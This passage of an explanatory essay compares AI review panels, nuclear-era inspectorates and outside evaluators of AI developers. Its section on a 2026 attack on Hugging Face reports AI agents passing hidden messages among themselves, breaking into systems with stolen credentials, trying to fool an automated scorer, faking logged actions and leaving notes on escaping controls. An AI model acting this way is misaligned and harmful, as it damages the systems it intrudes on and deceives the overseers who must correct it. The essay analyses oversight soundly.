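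The most awkward criticism is that the panel warned against relying on developers' tests of their own models, then supported its claims about rapid progress with what Tucker and colleagues call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Developer-adjacent evidence is a broad category. The panel took its chart of test scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and cited work by METR. Neither is a developer, but METR depends on developers for access, and OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart. Excluding such evidence would have meant leaving out most of what anyone knows about the newest models, but the panel could have stated who produced each figure, who paid for it, and whether anyone else had reproduced it.

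Tucker and colleagues also thought the report had neglected harms that existing systems already cause in favor of catastrophic risks from the newest models. That criticism is harder to accept, because the report has long passages on neglected languages, sexual deepfakes and children. India's delegate had worried in June that the panel might focus only on risks, of any kind. No choice of emphasis would satisfy everybody, but readers could judge the panel's choice if its members explained how they ranked their topics.

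The panel had already answered some of this criticism. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that members continually update their disclosures and that access to meetings and documents is strictly limited. This confidentiality protects members from their employers and governments, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether the protection works. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish records of its deliberations. If the records named members, those from countries that punish dissent might speak less freely, as Soviet delegates did at Pugwash. Publishing the competing arguments without names would address most of the criticism with little risk.

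In a September press release, the panel stated that the UN does not review or approve its findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The people who help with drafting take instructions on content only from the panel. The secretariat's location is still a weakness. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had been unwilling to entrust this work to the UN's digital office, which has its own policy interests, and wanted a wider group of UN agencies to do it. Staff from several agencies do take part, but the digital office coordinates them and raises the money.

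### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older review, the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford, describes how the review worked in its first year.

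A group of writers from different institutions and countries drafted the text. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN commented on drafts and could record dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. Ireland's representative complained in a note in the interim version that the general tone was "excessively negative". This is a good way to handle governments, because it let readers see Ireland's objection without letting Ireland change the text.

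The report covers only the risks of advanced, general-purpose AI. Its writers used published sources and had no arrangement for receiving companies' confidential data. They could cite work that had not been peer-reviewed, because much important AI research never is.

The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a discussion of the second edition that February. Asked what had changed in a year, Bengio pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, can use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, which leaves people less able to supervise them. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning was early and specific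 but did not prevent the attack. This is a further difficulty for premise 3, the claim that outside corrections affect policy.

### What became of the Carnegie proposal

Pouget and colleagues, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thought that no single review could do everything governments wanted, because including every country makes a review slow, covering every subject makes it shallow, and accepting only peer-reviewed research makes it out of date. They therefore proposed two reviews.

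The UN would run the first, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks and report every few years. Scientists would control the second, which would report at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. It would continue the British-led report but with a permanent home and broader membership. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts and found none ideal. The network of national AI safety institutes had too few countries, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development consisted mostly of rich countries, and the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, had unreliable funding.

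Two reviews now exist, but they do not divide the work as the proposal intended. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a purely scientific process because they feared it would weaken the focus on AI's risks without winning governments' commitment. The UN chose something close to such a process, keeping the scientists apart from governments, which discuss policy in a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The British-led report has continued and still has a British secretariat.

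Both reviews are therefore led by scientists, published annually and chaired by Bengio. Having the same chair makes it easier to avoid contradictions and duplicated work, but it also makes agreement between the reviews weaker confirmation of their findings than it looks.

### Government approval and original data

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations over the UN AI Panel, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that such a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that each can undermine the other. Governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in, but letting them edit the findings makes readers distrust the result. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such link. The two groups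 mostly agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel.

The IPCC gives far more power to governments, which help choose the questions and comment on drafts. Representatives of 195 countries approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the full report. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of understating the effects of climate change to reach political compromise.

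UNSCEAR, the UN committee on radiation, is closer to the UN AI Panel in this respect. Governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics.

Bengio defended the separation at the press conference in July. He said that mixing what is true with what people want distorts the truth, as in the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem without much result. Both were probably right. The United States objected to the panel from the start and could have used line-by-line approval to stop or weaken the report. But without that approval, the American government has not committed itself to any of the findings.

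The table applies the five questions about independence to the four bodies.

| Body | Members' employers | Money | Data | Questions | Control of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Universities, companies and others | Three governments, a private fund and UN staff support | Published research, partly from developers | Broad scope from the General Assembly, topics from the panel | The panel |
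| International AI Safety Report | Mostly universities and research groups | Mainly the British government | Published research, partly from developers | Scope from the governments at Bletchley Park | The chair |
| IPCC | Mostly universities and public institutes | Governments | Published research, much of it from public measurements | Governments and scientists | Scientists, but governments approve the summary |
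| UNSCEAR | Institutions in member countries | The UN and governments | Governments' measurements and published research | General Assembly and the committee | The committee |

The two AI reviews do well on control of the text, better than the IPCC, but they are weakest on data. None of the four bodies runs its own experiments, but climate scientists can use thermometers and satellites that public agencies operate, and an oil company cannot decide which temperatures those scientists see. UNSCEAR could compare fallout measurements from rival governments. For the newest AI models, only the companies whose products are under review have a complete set of measurements.

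Pouget and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries. A body such as a national AI safety institute would receive confidential results from companies, remove commercial secrets and anything that could help an attacker, and pass the rest to the scientists who write the reviews. One participant in the workshop behind their paper reported that companies were interested. Companies that took part voluntarily could still hold back their worst results. A legal duty to report would limit that choice, and the paper also mentions safe-harbour rules, which would protect companies from penalties for honest disclosure.

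## Bodies that would test, inspect and investigate AI developers

An inspection body has the access needed to test systems, examine records or investigate incidents. A review panel lacks that access, so it can report that only the developer has tested a model but cannot repeat the test. Governments eventually gave nuclear inspectors such access by treaty and statute, after failing to agree on a bolder plan. AI developers have mostly granted it by invitation, so they also decide how much access to give.

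### Why the authors of the 1946 plan distrusted inspection

In January 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, chaired the group. The other members were three business executives and Robert Oppenheimer, who taught the rest of the group the physics.

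The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that international inspectors could not hold countries to a promise not to build bombs if those countries kept running their own nuclear plants. Enriching uranium for a reactor takes most of the effort needed to enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors who found an enrichment plant would learn little about its owner's intentions. They would also have to pry into factories in countries that already distrusted each other. The report warned that few able scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

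The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries would keep safer activities, such as medical research. This would make inspection much easier, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority's staff would also do research, including on explosives, so that they could recognise new dangers.

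The consultants overestimated how well chemists could "denature" plutonium to make it useless for bombs. Their point about staff has held up better, since an AI inspectorate that only checked paperwork would struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. But applied to AI, the rest of their solution would require an international body to train the most powerful models itself, and no government has offered to hand its leading companies' work to such a body.

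Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, which would have removed the Soviet Union's protection in the Security Council. The Soviet government wanted countries to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before settling the details of control, but the Americans would give up theirs only after controls were working. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

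### What the IAEA can inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, was the kind of inspectorate the consultants had thought too weak. At first it inspected only what governments agreed to show it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member countries without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The treaty does not require this of the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China, which let the agency see only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

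Inspectors mostly check accounts. A plant starts the year with a stock S of plutonium, receives R, sends out D and has E left at the end. The material unaccounted for is

MUF = S + R − D − E

No plant can measure its plutonium exactly, so the amount measured can differ from the amount on record even if nobody has taken any. If a large plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could reach 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

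North Korea's case shows what the agency can and cannot achieve. In 1992 its inspectors took samples showing that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused the agency's request to see two waste sites, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the matter to the Security Council. The inspectors had found the false declaration fourteen years before North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but they could only report it.

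### Separating the promoter from the regulator

In the United States, the AEC continued to both promote and regulate nuclear power until the mid-1970s. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the official rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency. Congress broke up the agency in October 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a separate administration took over research, promotion and weapons.

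The split was incomplete. No outside regulator took charge of the weapons plants, and the board that Congress created in 1988 to oversee their safety can recommend changes but cannot order them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny also concluded that the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

Even so, the commission found useful answers to two problems that AI inspectors now face. It stations its own inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, where they see daily operations but do not depend on the plants' owners for their careers. The companies pay most of the cost through fees required by law, so a company that dislikes an inspector's report cannot respond by cancelling a contract.

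### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders said in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month. Supporters can point out that the IAEA has persuaded governments to admit foreign inspectors they do not trust. Inspectors could also count the specialised chips used to train AI, because the newest models require large numbers of them and few companies can make them.

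However, counting chips would not reveal where a finished model had gone. The IAEA's accounting can detect stolen plutonium because less material remains than the records show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show that a copy had been taken.

The IAEA's membership rules are an even worse fit. An exact copy would exempt the countries with the most powerful technology from inspection, and in AI those are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting inspection, and nobody has settled what an AI agency would offer them. The IAEA checks declarations about materials, such as plutonium, whose dangers scientists already understand. An AI agency would first need people who could establish what AI models do, and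 a domestic nuclear regulator with inspectors inside the plants is a better precedent for that work. The IAEA is more relevant to the later problem of showing a rival government that a promise has been kept.

### Government testers who need permission

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, usually before their release. The institute has no legal right to see the models, but its staff work for the state, so a developer cannot fire them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

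In September 2026 the institute lost some of its access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it beforehand, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes as a first for an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access. Later that month, according to Politico's sources, the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies".

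The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the block was only partial. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the American government had reversed its decision, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

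British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off most of the exchange of information between the two countries, and they did not fully restore it until 1958. The 2026 dispute took only weeks to resolve, but it also arose because an ally's assessors could work only while another government thought it convenient.

The American government has a stake in its companies' success, and President Trump has praised their "tremendous self-policing", as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. British testers are a useful check because they answer to a different government, though that government also wants AI investment.

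### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of what invited outsiders can do. OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

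Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. Six of the questions closely matched ones METR had already published. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour.

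OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers wrote in their drafts that the sample was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

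To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although they could see only a little over 90% of the activity because of gaps in the transcripts.

#### What the inquiry corrected

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the inquiry, they attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to the hacking test, as press accounts had said. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier, and they suspected that the scorer would read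 their transcripts and notice that they had cheated. OpenAI was not in fact using a scorer that read transcripts.

This is the kind of correction to expect if premise 2 is true, and it matters for safety. A company that thinks its agents were trying to get answers might hide the answers better, but it has a harder problem if it knows they were trying to deceive an overseer.

#### What the inquiry could not check

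The researchers could investigate only events from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers also could not assess the company's safeguards or planned repairs. They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

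Some evidence was gone before the investigators arrived. Redwood Research writes in its web version of the report that activity by the agents crashed the software store on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages on an earlier board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The public would perhaps most like an outsider to judge whether that restart was reasonable, but the question was outside the terms of the inquiry.

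The three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. The reading agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary described an agent using stolen credentials to submit a malicious change but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the reading agents had lied but could not rule it out. The attackers had also faked some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes that the researchers found were small tests.

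METR knew that this was less than a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that investigators should trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, a process that might take weeks or months.

#### Who controlled the published text

The report came out on 26 August. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The researchers had secured the right to describe the general terms of their work, and they stated that the text mentioned every important removal they knew of. Readers can therefore tell roughly what is missing, unlike the AEC's readers in the 1950s.

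In a footnote, the researchers say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and removals. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they softened a finding, but investigators who depend on invitations will always have this worry. American air-crash investigators don't, because the law gives them the wreckage and records whether or not the airline agrees.

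OpenAI published its own 37-page account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It says that OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's July account. METR's transcripts and Hugging Face's account agree that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July.

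State attorneys general tried another route, writing in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They cited accounts of an agent that left notes on how to escape the company's controls, and of tests in which monitoring had been disconnected. These accounts concern the company's conduct, which the invited researchers had agreed not to examine. Attorneys general can usually demand documents from a company they suspect of breaking state law, but they lack METR's expertise, and a proper investigating body would need both.

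### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. METR and Redwood each tried a version of this with one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI escorted the researchers and kept their laptops on its premises. They found weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents and gave it a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed and had not verified its fixes.

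On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By late November, both companies had started, on different terms.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic said it would pay directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture may do honest work, but it is not financially independent of Anthropic, so readers would have to take its good faith on trust.

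In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks. Those examiners have similar access, but the banks cannot ask them to leave.

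At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels for outside evaluators, groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know the evaluators' level to judge a claim that "independent experts" have examined a model.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI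 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

The restriction on employees' statements is serious because staff often know what the documents leave out. They may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell an on-site evaluator. Developers also worry, legitimately, that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a competitor. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators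 would help both sides.

### From promises to legal duties

The White House accord of 29 September commits six technology companies, including the leading American developers, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could therefore choose an auditor, who may only check whether it follows its own safety rules, instead of an evaluator, who tests what the company's models do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

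The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to a nuclear regulator's than the British institute's are.

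But the Act mainly governs models on the European market. The model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the Commission might have had trouble applying the Act to it. This gap is important because a developer's most capable system is often one that nobody outside the company has used.

Illinois and California have turned to audit laws. Their effect will depend on whether auditors can test models or only read policies, who chooses and pays the auditors, and how much of the results the public can see. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developers write those summaries themselves. At the federal level,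 Reuters reported that President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The announcement is not a statute, and a later announcement could reverse it.

### The scientists' proposal for an international body

Scientists had asked for more than this two years earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of them called on countries to set up national AI authorities to respond to incidents, and eventually an international body to prevent the development of the most dangerous models.

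The open letter of 13 October 2026, signed by 463 scientists, is more specific. Its first recommendation is that developers and testers of models capable of hacking adopt strong containment at once, starting with "air gapping", which means keeping the models on computers with no connection to outside networks. Governments and experts should then establish an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting such models. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter as calling this transparency necessary "for both learning and accountability purposes".

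*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They partly agree with Yann LeCun, who blames engineering failures, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Someone who shares his view of AI could still support the proposal, because incident registries are meant for engineering failures.

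The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents is a closer parallel to this proposal than the IAEA's inspections. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April that year, and the Soviet government announced nothing until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In September governments agreed on the convention, which obliges them to tell their neighbours promptly about such accidents. They negotiated it quickly because it required countries only to report accidents, and it lets them decide whether to report those involving nuclear weapons. An AI registry that left out unreleased models would have a similar gap.

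A registry is also only as good as its reports, and a developer may be unaware of an incident or prefer to keep quiet. Victims, employees and security firms should therefore be able to report too. If they do, the overlap gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose developers report A incidents, other people report B, and C of these appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the true total is about

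N = A × B / C

If developers reported 40 incidents, others reported 30, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 60. The registry would hold 50 of them, so about 10 would be missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish. For AI, the estimate will usually be too low, because spectacular incidents are likely to appear on both lists and quiet ones are likely to appear on neither. Even a low estimate would still show governments that the registry was incomplete.

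The proposed body would set standards and keep records. The letter's published recommendations do not give it inspectors, so it would need help from national regulators to check a developer's account of a reported failure.

### Review panels and inspection bodies compared

The table compares two panels that review evidence with bodies that carry out inspections or would receive reports. Among the AI bodies, only the European Commission has the legal power both to obtain access and to impose penalties. METR has the deepest access, at Anthropic, but cannot require the company to continue it.

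| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | Publication | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel (review) | UN General Assembly | Donors and UN staff support | Published research | The panel decides | None |
| International AI Safety Report (review) | Governments chose the chair, who leads the experts | Mainly Britain | Published research | The chair decides | None |
| IAEA (inspection) | Member governments | Member governments | Rights under treaties, but weapons states choose what to offer | Mostly confidential, with reports to its board | Can refer a country to the Security Council |
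| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (inspection) | President and Senate | Mostly compulsory fees from companies | Legal right to enter civilian plants | Most inspection reports are public | Can fine companies and close plants |
| UK AI Security Institute (inspection) | British government | British government | Voluntary, and subject to American policy | Selected findings | None |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face (investigation) | OpenAI invited them | Their own funds, plus free use of models | Transcripts, messages and staff, within agreed dates | OpenAI could remove non-public information | None |
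| METR at Anthropic (inspection) | Anthropic invited it | METR takes no payment for assessments | Close to an employee's | METR decides, with narrow removals | None |
| European Commission (inspection) | EU governments and Parliament | EU budget | Can demand documents and model access | Must protect trade secrets | Can fine developers and withdraw models |
| Scientists' proposed body (standards and registry) | Not settled | Not settled | Incident reports from developers | Incidents eventually public | Reporting would be compulsory |
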